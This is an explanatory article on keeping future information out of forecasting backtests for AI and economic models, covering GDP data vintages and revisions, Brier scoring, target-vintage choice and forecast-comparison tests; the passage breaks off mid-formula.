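# Keeping future information out of AI forecasting tests with real-time data methods

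## How information from the future enters a forecasting test

A forecasting test measures how well a person, a statistical model or an AI system predicts unknown events or figures. The result is meaningful only if the forecaster had no access to the answers. Researchers often test on past events because the answers are already available, but information about the outcomes can then reach the forecaster by several routes. *Temporal leakage* is the general name for any such route. *Look-ahead bias* is the resulting error in the measured skill, usually in the forecaster's favour.

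Economists encountered this problem decades ago. Statistical agencies revise their figures after publishing them, so a researcher who tests a model on today's figures for 1990 is using numbers that nobody had in 1990. In response, economists stored the data as they stood on each past date and re-ran forecasts on those versions. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the problem harder because they learn from vast collections of text that may report the events a tester later asks them to predict.

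### What a forecasting question contains

A forecasting question asks for the probability of an event, or for a figure that nobody has yet published. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write the yes-or-no case as P(Z = 1 | I_t), where the outcome Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster has to answer at time t, called the *forecast origin* or as-of date. The question resolves on a later date τ, when somebody checks the outcome against a rule fixed in advance. The *information set* I_t is everything the forecaster could have known at the origin. A forecast is admissible only if it depends on nothing outside that set.

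The information set includes published statistics, news, and other people's forecasts, such as the price on a prediction market. A *crowd forecast* is a probability taken from a market or a group of human forecasters at a stated time, and many tests of AI systems use one as the standard to beat.

The resolution rule needs careful wording. Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, offers a contract on the quarterly growth of US gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy. Its terms specify the measure (the seasonally adjusted, annualised percentage change in real GDP from the preceding quarter) and the agency whose figure is used, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Revisions made after the contract expires do not affect the result.

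### Backtests and live tests

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask it about events that have not happened yet, record its answers and wait for the outcomes. This is called a *live test*. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call it the gold standard, but it can take months or years, which is too slow for a developer who wants to know this week whether a change to the system helped.

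Most researchers therefore use a *backtest*. They pick a past date, try to restrict the forecaster to what was public by then, ask about events that have since resolved, and score the answers immediately. They can repeat this as often as they like and compare each new model on the day it is released. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that live benchmarks are realistic but slow, while backtests are fast but vulnerable to leaked answers.

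Economists routinely backtest their models, and they distinguish a strict version of the test from a loose one, as the econometrician Michael Clements explains in his section of *Forecasting*, an encyclopaedic review (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020). In a real-time test, the model gets the data exactly as they stood on the date each forecast is made from, called the origin. In a pseudo-real-time test, the researcher cuts the series off at the right period but takes the numbers from the newest version available, which may make the model look better than it would have been in use. Researchers usually run either kind as a *rolling-origin evaluation*, repeating the forecast from many successive origins so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky period.

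All of this assumes that the forecaster can be kept from using knowledge of what happened later. A conventional statistical model can be, because it contains only what the researcher estimates from the data supplied. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, contrasts this with human traders, whom nobody backtests because a trader who knows the result of the 2016 Brexit vote cannot say what he would have done before it as if he did not know. A language model has the same problem with outcomes covered in its training data.

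A language model can be backtested because it has a *training cutoff*, the date when its training data is said to end. A tester can ask about events between the cutoff and the present. FutureSearch estimates that this window covers a few months for current models, and going back a year or more would mean using an older and weaker model. Paleka and colleagues point out, however, that developers publish the cutoff to tell users where answers become unreliable, without promising that the model saw nothing later. They add that the cutoff may refer only to the main round of training, while later rounds add newer material. The model's release date is the safer limit, provided that nobody adds newer facts to the standing instructions the model receives.

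### The Brier score and the Brier Index

Most tests in this field use the *Brier score*. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, defines it for a single question as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain in Washington tomorrow and a 30% chance that US economic growth this quarter will exceed 4%. It rains, and growth is below 4%. The forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on the rain question and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on the growth question, for an average of 0.065. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

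Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The second term is zero only when f equals p, so both exaggeration and excessive caution worsen the expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Even an honest forecaster cannot remove the first term, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A good score may therefore only mean that the questions were easy, which is why Paleka and colleagues warn against comparing Brier scores across sets of questions with different base rates.

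Squared probabilities are awkward to read, so *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, proposes the *Brier Index*, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, and complete confidence in the wrong answer every time scores 0. The forecaster in the example scores 74.5. The index is not a percentage of correct answers. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side every time but scores only 51.

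The index also lacks the Brier score's strict properness. Its makers first claimed it was strictly proper, but withdrew the claim in an addendum of 5 March 2026 after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 100%. This incentive to exaggerate fades as the number of independent questions grows. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, because the square root is taken after averaging.

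A leaked answer improves a forecaster's scores without any change in its skill. If the forecaster in the example had known that growth would fall short of 4% and had answered 0% instead of 30%, its average Brier score would have dropped from 0.065 to 0.02 and its index would have risen from 74.5 to 85.9.

### One question and five ways in

The growth question asks whether US real GDP will grow at an annual rate of more than 4% in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose the forecast origin is 15 September 2026, and a researcher poses the question as a backtest that December to a model trained on text up to the end of November.

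On 15 September the latest official figure for second-quarter growth was 1.5%, from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). On 30 September BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised it to 2.2%. The same release raised first-quarter growth from 2.1% to 2.5%, because the agency's annual update of its accounts began that day, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. BEA published its *first release* for the third quarter, the first value an agency publishes for a period, on 29 October. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4%. On 25 November BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised that to 4.3%.

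The future can get into this one test in five places.

1. The input figures: if the researcher downloads the GDP series in December, the model sees growth of 2.2% for the second quarter, where a forecaster in mid-September saw 1.5%.
2. The retrieved documents: a model with a search tool may come across the Axios story by Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, which gives the answer in its headline. Filtering the search by date does not reliably keep such pages out.
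3. The model's weights, the numbers in which it stores what it learned: if that story or one like it was in the training text, the model may be able to recall the figure without searching for anything.
4. The selection of questions: a researcher who writes questions in December may settle on a threshold of 4% because growth of 4.3% made the news. In September other thresholds would have seemed just as natural.
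5. The version of the figure used for scoring: against the first release of 3.4% the answer is No, and against the estimate of 25 November it is Yes.

### What is old and what is new

Both the input figures and the scoring figure can change after they are first published, a problem economists already knew about. Agencies publish early estimates from incomplete source data because people want the numbers quickly, then correct them as more data arrive. Each later change is a *revision*, and the series exactly as it stood on a given date is a *vintage*. To avoid this problem in the inputs, a test should use the vintage from the forecast origin, which for this question is the one showing 1.5%.

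The *target vintage* is the published version of a figure against which a forecast is scored. No single vintage is right for scoring, but the researcher has to name one. An early figure is available soon, while a later one rests on fuller data. Kalshi's *GDPYEAR* specifies the advance estimate for its contract on annual growth. The choice can change a score considerably. The forecaster who gave 30% to growth above 4% scores 0.09 on that question under the first release and 0.49 under the second estimate. When the rain question is included, the forecaster's Brier Index is 74.5 under the first release and 48.5 under the second estimate, which is slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. A researcher who chooses the target vintage after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the more flattering score.

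Biased question selection is also an old problem. Financial researchers call one version of it survivorship bias, which arises when failed companies drop out of the records used to test a strategy. The problem is greater when a forecaster can reason about its own situation. Paleka and colleagues compare the tester to a time traveller whose choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a set of questions resolved by December 2026 includes one asking whether growth would exceed 4% in any quarter from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2028. The answer must be Yes, because nobody could have confirmed a No by then. A model that knows when the test is taking place can work this out without knowing anything about the economy. Paleka and colleagues propose including a question only if the tester could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the time of the test.

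AI models introduce a new problem because their weights can contain future information. Xu and colleagues separate *feature leakage*, in which the material supplied to the forecaster contains later information, from *parametric leakage*, in which the model absorbed the outcomes during training. A researcher can deal with feature leakage by controlling the input. For the GDP question, that would mean supplying the September vintage, cutting off the web and telling the model that today is 15 September 2026. These steps would not remove what the model had already learned from text written in October and November.

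Training data can reveal the outcome of a test question even if it doesn't contain the question itself. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the mechanism using two dates, the as-of date and a later training cutoff. Events between these dates settle the outcome and also shape what people write during that period. A late-November article about interest rates, for example, might mention how strongly the economy grew over the summer. A model trained on enough such passages could lean towards Yes without having seen the question or the official figure. Any question that resolves between the two dates is exposed to this kind of leakage.

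However, a recently trained model also has a fair advantage, called *recency*. A model with a cutoff in August 2026 was trained on more text about that summer's economy than one with a cutoff in 2025, so it should forecast the third quarter better. Recency tends to help on the same questions as leakage, those close to the training cutoff, so the two are hard to tell apart from scores alone.

A live test avoids most of these difficulties. If the model answers on 15 September and the researcher stores the answer, no article, training text or revised series available to the model can contain the third-quarter figure, because BEA has not yet produced one. The researcher also has to choose the question before knowing the result. The target vintage still has to be chosen beforehand. In a backtest, the researcher can use stored data to keep later revisions out of the input figures. But to keep later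 information out of the model's weights, the researcher has to ask about events after the training cutoff or find a model whose training text stops before the forecast origin.

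## The Philadelphia Fed's record of economic data as first published

A researcher can supply the model with the September GDP figures only if somebody kept them, because the tables on a statistical agency's website normally show the newest values. Croushore (2026) writes in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time* that most researchers who studied forecasts ignored revisions altogether until archives of old data became available. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built the best known of those archives at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, one of the regional banks of the US central bank.

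### Building the archive

*A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a project, begun in 1991, to collect the data an analyst could have looked up on the 15th day of the middle month of each quarter, starting in November 1965. Croushore and Stark chose that day because participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American poll, make their forecasts at about that time, and one early purpose of the archive was to test those forecasts. Each vintage contains the full history available on its date, which for most variables goes back to the first quarter of 1947. The early version covered 23 variables, including output and its components, the money supply, unemployment, consumer prices and interest rates.

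Student interns typed in most of the figures from old government publications. Croushore and Stark (2000) explain in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* that dating the figures was harder than typing them. A publication might print a revised figure without the date it had become public, and a difference of a week could determine whether the figure belonged in the February vintage or the May one. When in doubt, Croushore and Stark left a figure out until they were sure the public had it. This is the right choice for a test of forecasting, because letting in future information is worse than giving the forecaster slightly less data. They caught typing errors by checking that components added up to totals and by plotting the growth rates.

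The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* is still in use. The bank updates it at the end of each month and also offers separate files of first, second and third releases.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs a second archive, ALFRED (Archival Federal Reserve Economic Data), which it launched in 2006 as a companion to FRED, its large public database. ALFRED records the dates on which each value was current, a span that FRED's *Real-Time Periods* calls the real-time period. In FRED's example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a US unemployment rate for January 1990 of 5.3% on 2 February 1990 and revised it to 5.4% on 8 March 1996. The real-time period of the 5.3% value therefore runs from 2 February 1990 to 7 March 1996.

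### The vintage triangle and the as-of lookup

Economists usually picture such an archive as a table with a row for each period and a column for each vintage. The table below arranges the GDP figures from the example question this way, as annualised percentage growth.

| Quarter | 15 Sept 2026 | 15 Oct 2026 | 15 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Q1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2026 Q2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
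| 2026 Q3 | – | – | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Each column contains everything a person could have downloaded on its date, and each row contains the successive values published for a single quarter. The lower left is empty because nobody can publish growth for a quarter before it ends, and over many years the filled cells form a triangle. The first filled cell in each row is the earliest value in the table for that quarter, and it would be the first release if the archive had a column for every release.

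The *as-of lookup* picks the value that was current on a given date. Suppose the archive stores records of the form (t, x, s, e), where x is a value for period t that was current from date s to date e, both included. Then for a forecast origin v:

L(t, v) = x, from the record for period t with s ≤ v ≤ e.

If no record fits, L(t, v) is undefined and the forecaster gets no value for period t. The defined values of L(t, v) are the series' contribution to the information set at v. In the table, L(2026 Q2, 15 September) is 1.5, L(2026 Q2, 1 December) is 2.2, and L(2026 Q3, 15 September) is undefined. A researcher who takes the December column and deletes the third quarter is running the pseudo-real-time test described earlier.

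FRED sets the real-time period to today by default, so a program that omits the date gets revised data without warning. The dates also have no time of day. BEA publishes GDP at 8:30 a.m., and a lookup for that date returns the new figure even if the forecast was due at 8:00. Using the previous day's vintage avoids this problem.

The archive also has to preserve mistakes. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* mentions an economic policy uncertainty index that showed a 300% spike in its 6 January 2021 release, which its publishers corrected the next day. A backtest with an origin of 6 January should include the spike, because forecasters had the uncorrected data that day.

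### Why the figures change

Most early revisions come from late source data. When BEA publishes its advance estimate, about a month after the quarter ends, some of the surveys and reports it needs have not arrived, so it fills the gaps with projections. Better evidence, such as tax records, usually arrives only the following year. BEA therefore revises its estimate in each of the next two months and then in annual updates over the following three years. Employment figures are also revised as more employers report after the first release. The FRED Blog describes a large revision for September 2017, after two hurricanes. The first release showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, while the second and third releases showed gains of up to 38,000.

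Seasonal adjustment also causes revisions. Agencies remove regular patterns, such as the jump in shopping before Christmas. They estimate those patterns from several years of data, so each new year of data changes the adjustments to earlier years. BEA cites research by Fixler and Grimm, who estimated that updated seasonal factors changed its GDP estimates by an average of 1.0 percentage point, ignoring sign.

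About every five years, BEA makes a benchmark revision, now called a comprehensive update, which adds large new data sources and can change what the agency counts and how it calculates growth. In October 1999 it began to treat software bought by businesses and government as investment instead of an office expense. In 2013 it did the same for research and development and the creation of artistic works, which was the main reason that update raised the dollar level of GDP by an average of 3.1% for 1993 to 2012. Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, which distorted growth in years far from the base. It then moved to chain weighting, which keeps updating the prices used as weights. Largely because of that switch, estimated growth in business investment in the early 1990s fell from 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage to 2.7% in the 1999 vintage.

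Croushore and Stark trace the revisions to the growth rate for the first quarter of 1977. The published figure was 5.2% in May 1977, 7.5% that August and 8.9% two years later. A benchmark revision in late 1980 raised it to 9.6%, but it was down to 5.6% by February 1986 and 5.0% in 2000. Comparing only the first and last of these values would miss the large revisions in between.

That quarter was unusually turbulent. BEA (2023) puts the average revision to quarterly GDP growth, ignoring sign, at 0.5 percentage point from the advance to the second estimate, 0.6 point from the advance to the third and 1.2 points from the advance to the latest. The early estimates correctly show the direction of GDP 95% of the time, and whether growth is above, near or below its trend about 78% of the time. BEA (2026) finds that revisions between the advance and third estimates have tended to shrink since 2000.

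### News and noise

A forecaster can correct for revisions only if they are predictable. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, distinguish two extreme cases. Let x be the first release, y the final value and r = y − x the revision.

In the noise case, the agency's first release x equals the final value y plus a measurement error u, so x = y + u, where u is unrelated to y. In the news case, x is the best possible forecast of y, and the agency later learns something new, so y = x + e, where e is unrelated to x and to everything else that was public when x came out. The two assumptions have different consequences, which can be checked against data.

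| | Noise: x = y + u | News: y = x + e |
|---|---|---|
| Revision r | −u | e |
| Covariance of r with the first release x | −Var(u) | 0 |
| Covariance of r with the final value y | 0 | Var(e) |
| Variances | Var(x) = Var(y) + Var(u) | Var(y) = Var(x) + Var(e) |

If revisions are noise, a high first release is probably too high. The best straight-line estimate of the final value y, given a first release x, is m + k(x − m), where m is average growth, k = Var(y) / (Var(y) + Var(u)), and u is the measurement error in the first release. Suppose growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then k = 9 / (9 + 2.25) = 0.8, and after a first release of 7% the forecaster should expect a final value of 6%, a downward revision of one point. If revisions are news, the best central guess is 7%, though the final value is still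 uncertain.

Both kinds of revision make a backtest on today's data unfair. News revisions add information that emerged after the forecast origin, and noise revisions remove errors that were in the data real forecasters had to use.

Mankiw and Shapiro examined US gross national product (GNP), then the headline measure of output, over the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. They compared successive estimates of each quarter, from a "flash" figure produced 15 days before the quarter ended to the value on record in February 1985, and held definitions constant to isolate the statistical revisions. The results favoured the view that revisions are news, meaning that they reflect information unavailable when the earlier estimates were made. The standard deviation of real growth rose from 3.8 percentage points in the flash estimates to 4.6 in the final ones, as expected if early estimates are efficient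 forecasts. The revisions had no significant correlation with earlier estimates, and neither interest rates nor share prices helped to predict them. One small revision, between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter, was predictable, but Mankiw and Shapiro suspected this was due to chance.

Unpredictable revisions can still be large. The revision to real growth from the estimate made 15 days after the quarter to the final value had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the early estimate showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would exceed 2%.

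The news result does not hold for every series. Mankiw and Shapiro note that early figures for the US money stock behaved like noise. Their sample is also small, at 28 quarters. Croushore cites later work that found predictable bias in the first releases of GDP in the G7 economies and of one US measure of inflation. Anyone who uses first releases as inputs should therefore test each series for such bias, using vintages, because a forecaster at the time could not have corrected for a bias that only later data revealed.

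### Three results that depended on the vintage

The composite index of leading indicators combines series that tend to turn before the wider economy, such as new orders, building permits, share prices and claims for unemployment benefit. Tests on revised data had suggested that it predicted industrial production well. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, repeated these tests with the provisional and partly revised index available at each date, re-estimating their equations as they moved forward in time. They found that the forecasts were substantially worse.

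Diebold and Rudebusch thought revised numbers were only part of the explanation. The keepers of the index had changed its components over time, and the two suspected that they picked components that fitted past recessions. Today's index might therefore do well on the 1970s because its designers knew what happened then. If so, replacing the revised numbers with the originally published ones, while keeping today's components, would still leave future information in the test. Diebold and Rudebusch avoided this by using the index as published at the time.

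McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, disputed both the result and the explanation. They also used the index as published, but they forecast growth rates instead of levels and replaced industrial production with a broader measure of current activity. In that test the index improved forecasts, and a change of components in 1996 did not account for the earlier failure. They attributed most such changes to better data or discontinued series, but conceded that the 1996 change removed two false alarms from the record and that they could not rule out overfitting. They wrote for the Conference Board, which publishes the index, so they had an interest in the result.

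A later paper supports a limited version of their case. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) found that the index had significant power to predict the growth of industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009. It also found that a popular shortcut, using real-time data for the index but final data for past industrial production, obscured this power. Mixing vintages can therefore hide a predictor's power as well as exaggerate it. The original finding is still a reason to be wary of tests on revised data, but it does not settle whether the index is useful.

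Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, found a similar problem in research on interest rates. The economist John Taylor had proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the short-term rate that the US central bank steers:

R = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5g

Here π is inflation over the past four quarters and g is the output gap, the percentage by which output differs from its estimated potential. The formula seemed to describe actual policy from 1987 to 1992 very well. But Taylor had used revised data, which policymakers did not have at the time.

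In the working-paper version, Orphanides (1997) rebuilt the formula's inputs from the forecasts that central bank staff prepared for policy meetings and the staff's estimates of potential output at the time. The gap between the formula and the actual interest rate had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage point with revised data and 0.68 with real-time data. Quarterly changes in the actual rate had a standard deviation of 0.54, so assuming no change would have predicted the rate better than applying the formula in real time. The largest quarterly difference between the formula's results with revised and real-time data was almost two percentage points.

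The choice of vintage also changed how past policy looked. In revised data, the central bank appeared to have held rates below the rate given by the formula in 1992, which some observers explained as help for an economy with financial troubles. In the data available at the time, the actual rate was above the formula's. Croushore and Stark explain this large difference by showing how much the growth figures were revised. In early October 1992, policymakers saw growth of 2.9% in the first quarter and 1.5% in the second. By 2000, those figures had been revised to 4.3% and 4.0%.

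Orphanides then estimated how strongly policy had responded to inflation. Revised data gave a response close to Taylor's 1.5. Real-time data gave a much weaker response to current inflation, in some versions close to zero, but a response near 1.5 to inflation forecast three or four quarters ahead. This suggests that policymakers were responding to expected inflation, a pattern the revised data had largely hidden. The estimates are rough because the sample has only 24 quarters. Data revisions also explain only part of the differences, since the real-time inputs include staff forecasts for a quarter that had not ended and an early estimate of potential output.

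Croushore and Stark ran the simplest comparison on their own data, and it gave the least dramatic result. Their model predicted output growth from its growth in the previous four quarters. Starting with the November 1965 vintage, they estimated the model, forecast average growth over the next four quarters, then moved ahead one quarter and repeated the process. They did this once with the vintage available at each step and once with the August 1999 vintage throughout. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical forecast miss, in percentage points for three target vintages.

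| Value used as the outcome | Real-time inputs | Revised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 vintage | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Value one year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Last value before a benchmark revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |

Forecasts made with revised inputs were very slightly worse than those made with the data available at the time, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Croushore and Stark suggest that the model's errors may have been so large that revisions hardly mattered. Individual forecasts did change. With the data available in May 1975, the model predicted that output would shrink by 3.0% over the coming year, while with revised data it predicted growth of 1.3%. Over separate five-year periods, the gap in typical error between the two sets of inputs was somewhat larger, at around 0.2 point.

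Croushore and Stark reviewed well-known studies and found that most held up on other vintages of the data, including a set of correlations that economists use to judge models of the business cycle. The exception was one study's estimate of how far unemployment falls after a rise in demand, which was much larger in later vintages. Researchers cannot tell which results are sensitive to the vintage without testing them. They now do this routinely for inflation forecasts, re-estimating each model every month on the data available at the time.

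In the table, changing the target moved the typical error by more than 0.4 point, while changing the inputs moved it by at most 0.05 point.

### Choosing the target vintage

The choice of estimate can change the answer to a yes-or-no question about US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2022. BEA's advance estimate in April was −1.4%. On 26 May, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary), First Quarter 2022* (2022) lowered it to −1.5%, mainly because of weaker figures for business inventories and housebuilding. On 29 June, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised Estimate)* (2022) lowered it again, to −1.6%.

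If a question asks whether growth will be below −1.45%, the answer is No under the advance estimate and Yes under the other two. As with the growth question for 2026, a forecaster's score depends on which estimate is the target, but here a revision of only a tenth of a point, small by BEA's standards, changes the answer.

Knowing the advance estimate beforehand would hardly have helped with a question that resolves on the second estimate. BEA (2021) gives the standard deviation of the revision between the two as 0.63 percentage point and notes that users can build a confidence interval from it. If revisions average zero and follow a normal distribution, an advance estimate of −1.4% leaves about a 47% chance that the second estimate will fall below −1.45%. If the question resolved on the advance estimate instead, the right forecast would be 0%. If the threshold were one percentage point from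 the advance estimate, the chance of the revision changing the answer would be about 6%.

Forecasts of the figure itself are less fragile. Take a forecast g made before the first release, and suppose revisions are pure news with an average of zero. Then the expected squared errors against the two targets are related by

E(y − g)² = E(x − g)² + Var(e).

Scoring against the later estimate adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected error, so everyone looks worse but the best forecaster is still the best. A forecaster with a typical error of 2 points against the advance estimate would have a typical error of about 2.1 points against the second estimate. This does not hold when revisions are predictable or when a new definition shifts the figures, because some forecasters will then be closer to the new figure for reasons unrelated to skill.

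Economists have not agreed on which version of the data to score forecasts against. Croushore lists six that researchers have used for US national accounts data and says there is no right answer, because revisions may never end. He adds that researchers seldom check whether a different choice would change their results.

The first release is available within about a month of the quarter's end, and later changes of method cannot affect it. It also suits a forecaster whose clients care about the announcement itself. But BEA fills in part of the figure with projections, so a forecaster gets credit for anticipating the agency's guesses as well as the economy. Some researchers prefer the third release, which comes two months later and includes more source data.

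Using the value published after a fixed lag, such as one year, allows time for better evidence and treats every quarter alike, but it requires a longer wait. A benchmark revision may also fall within the lag for some quarters, in which case the forecast is scored against a definition that did not exist when it was made.

Scoring forecasts against the last value published before a benchmark revision avoids that. Croushore argues that someone who forecast GDP growth in 1994 was forecasting the fixed-weight measure then in use and should not be judged against the chain-weighted measure that replaced it in 1996. A forecaster in 1971 also could not have anticipated the 2013 decision to count intellectual property as investment. This target compares each forecast with the best measurement of what it was predicting. But the scores then rest on data of very different ages, because one quarter's figure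 may have had several years of corrections by the time of the benchmark and another's only a few months.

The latest value draws on the fullest evidence and the most recent methods, and BEA uses it as the main standard for judging its own early estimates. It suits a researcher who wants to know how well forecasters understood what happened, but scores based on it change as the data are revised. A forecast of 5% for the first quarter of 1977 would have been off by 0.2 percentage points in May of that year, off by 4.6 points in 1981 and exactly right in 2000. A score against the latest value can be reproduced only if the researcher records the download date. The same is true for an AI benchmark that resolves its questions from whatever a database shows on the day of scoring.

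## Inflation forecasts re-run month by month on the data of the time

A researcher with an archive of data vintages and a target chosen in advance can rerun a forecasting model for each past month in turn. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) did this for eight models of US inflation, running each model once on the data available at the time and once on today's revised figures. Their results depend on choices that are easy to get wrong, starting with the procedure.

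### The procedure

A rolling-origin evaluation has seven steps.

1. Fix the forecast origins, the horizon h (how far ahead to forecast), the models, their settings and the target vintage.
2. At the first origin v, look up L(t, v), the value current on that date, for every series and period t.
3. Transform the values, for example from price levels into yearly inflation, using only figures from that vintage.
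4. Estimate each model on past examples whose outcomes were public by v.
5. Forecast the value h periods ahead and store the forecast with its date.
6. Move to the next origin and repeat steps 2 to 5.
7. Score the stored forecasts against the target vintage.

A pseudo-real-time test differs only in step 2, where the values come from today's vintage.

In step 4 the researcher also chooses how much history to use. An expanding window keeps every observation since a fixed starting date. A rolling window covers a fixed length of recent history, say ten years, and drops the oldest month when it adds a new one. The expanding window gives steadier estimates if the economy behaves the same way throughout. The rolling window adapts faster when the economy changes, but its estimates are noisier. Both count as rolling-origin evaluation because the forecast origin moves forward in both.

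Re-estimating at every forecast origin can overturn a result that appears to hold over the full sample. Croushore found a clear bias over the whole period in professional forecasts of corporate profits as a share of GDP. At each origin, he used the average past error to correct the next forecast, as someone could have done at the time. The bias kept changing, so the correction significantly improved the forecasts only when he scored them against the most recent data vintage.

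The condition in step 4 that outcomes must already be public is easy to break. Suppose the origin is 20 June 2024, the latest inflation figure is for May, and the horizon is twelve months. Each training example pairs conditions in one month with inflation a year later, so the newest usable example pairs May 2023 with May 2024. The researcher also has data on conditions from June 2023 to May 2024, but the matching outcomes, for June 2024 to May 2025, are not yet public. A program that trains on every row dated before the origin would include those outcomes.

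Ahmed (2026) states the rule formally in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*. If an agency first publishes a value on date r, a model may train on it only at forecast origins v ≥ r. If the target is the value in force k days later, the condition becomes v ≥ r + k. Ahmed's proposed system, VINTAGE-TS, would add revision histories to the inputs of Chronos-2, a foundation model pretrained on many time series to forecast new ones. Ahmed has run the software only on synthetic data and without Chronos-2, so there is no evidence yet that the system improves forecasts of real series.

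### Which vintages to estimate on

Most professional forecasters estimate their models on the newest vintage they have. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2001), in *The Use and Abuse of “Real-Time” Data in Economic Forecasting*, argue that forecasters should usually avoid this. In a vintage from June 2024, the figures for 2004 reflect twenty years of revisions, while those for spring 2024 have hardly been revised. A model estimated on that vintage mostly captures relationships among heavily revised figures, but the forecaster then applies it to newly released ones.

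Their remedy is to give every training example the inputs as they stood at the time. In the vintage triangle, this means using the cells along the diagonal edge instead of the last column, which the conventional method uses. The conventional method can even show a relationship where none exists. If revisions to employment tend to move with revisions to GDP, heavily revised employment figures will seem to predict GDP even if the early figures are useless for predicting it.

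Koenig and colleagues recommend using the first release as the outcome in each training example, even when the forecaster wants to predict the revised figure. If revisions are news, training on revised outcomes only adds variation that no input can explain. For their model, they calculate that using first releases instead of revised outcomes lowers the expected squared forecast error by 6.5% with 20 training observations but by only 0.7% with 200.

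They tested this by predicting current-quarter GDP growth from monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points for the 32 quarters from 1990 to 1997, measured against the data available in January 1999.

| Data used to estimate the model | Error |
|---|---|
| First-release outcomes, inputs as known at the time | 1.40 |
| Newest outcomes at each origin, inputs as known at the time | 1.62 |
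| Newest vintage at each origin for both | 1.71 |
| January 1999 vintage throughout | 1.86 |

The Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts, had an error of 1.48. The pseudo-real-time test, in the last row of the table, understated how accurate the model could have been in use. This evidence comes from a single application, and the argument for first-release outcomes depends on revisions being unpredictable. Koenig and colleagues tested that assumption on their data and narrowly failed to reject it at the 5% level (p = 0.055).

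### The Diebold–Mariano test

A lower error over 32 quarters may be luck. The usual check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of two forecasters for the same outcome, and take the difference between their squares at each origin t:

d_t = e₁,t² − e₂,t²

If the forecasters are equally accurate, d averages zero in the long run. The test divides its observed average d̄ over N forecasts by an estimate of that average's standard error:

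DM = d̄ / √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γ_{h−1}) / N]

Here γ₀ is the variance of d, and γ_k is the covariance between values of d that are k origins apart. In a large sample, a result beyond ±1.96 would occur about 5% of the time if the forecasters were equally good.

The formula includes covariances because the forecasts overlap. Twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of future, so a jump in oil prices that autumn makes both less accurate. Suppose the correlation between values of d falls in a straight line from 1 to zero as the gap between them grows from zero to twelve months. The sum in the formula is then 12γ₀, and 204 monthly forecasts are only as informative as 17 independent ones. A common small-sample correction, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies DM by √[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N], which shrinks it by about 6% here.

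*Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) describes a further problem that data revisions can cause. Suppose inflation follows y = βx + u, but the forecaster sees x + w, where w is noise that a later revision will remove. Even with the correct β, the forecast error is u − βw, and its covariance with the observed input is −β Var(w). Because this covariance is not zero, the average squared error is sensitive to small mistakes in the estimate of β, and the standard formula leaves out the uncertainty they add. News revisions do not cause this problem.

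Their corrected variance is

Ω = S + 2(1 − ln(1 + q)/q) × C

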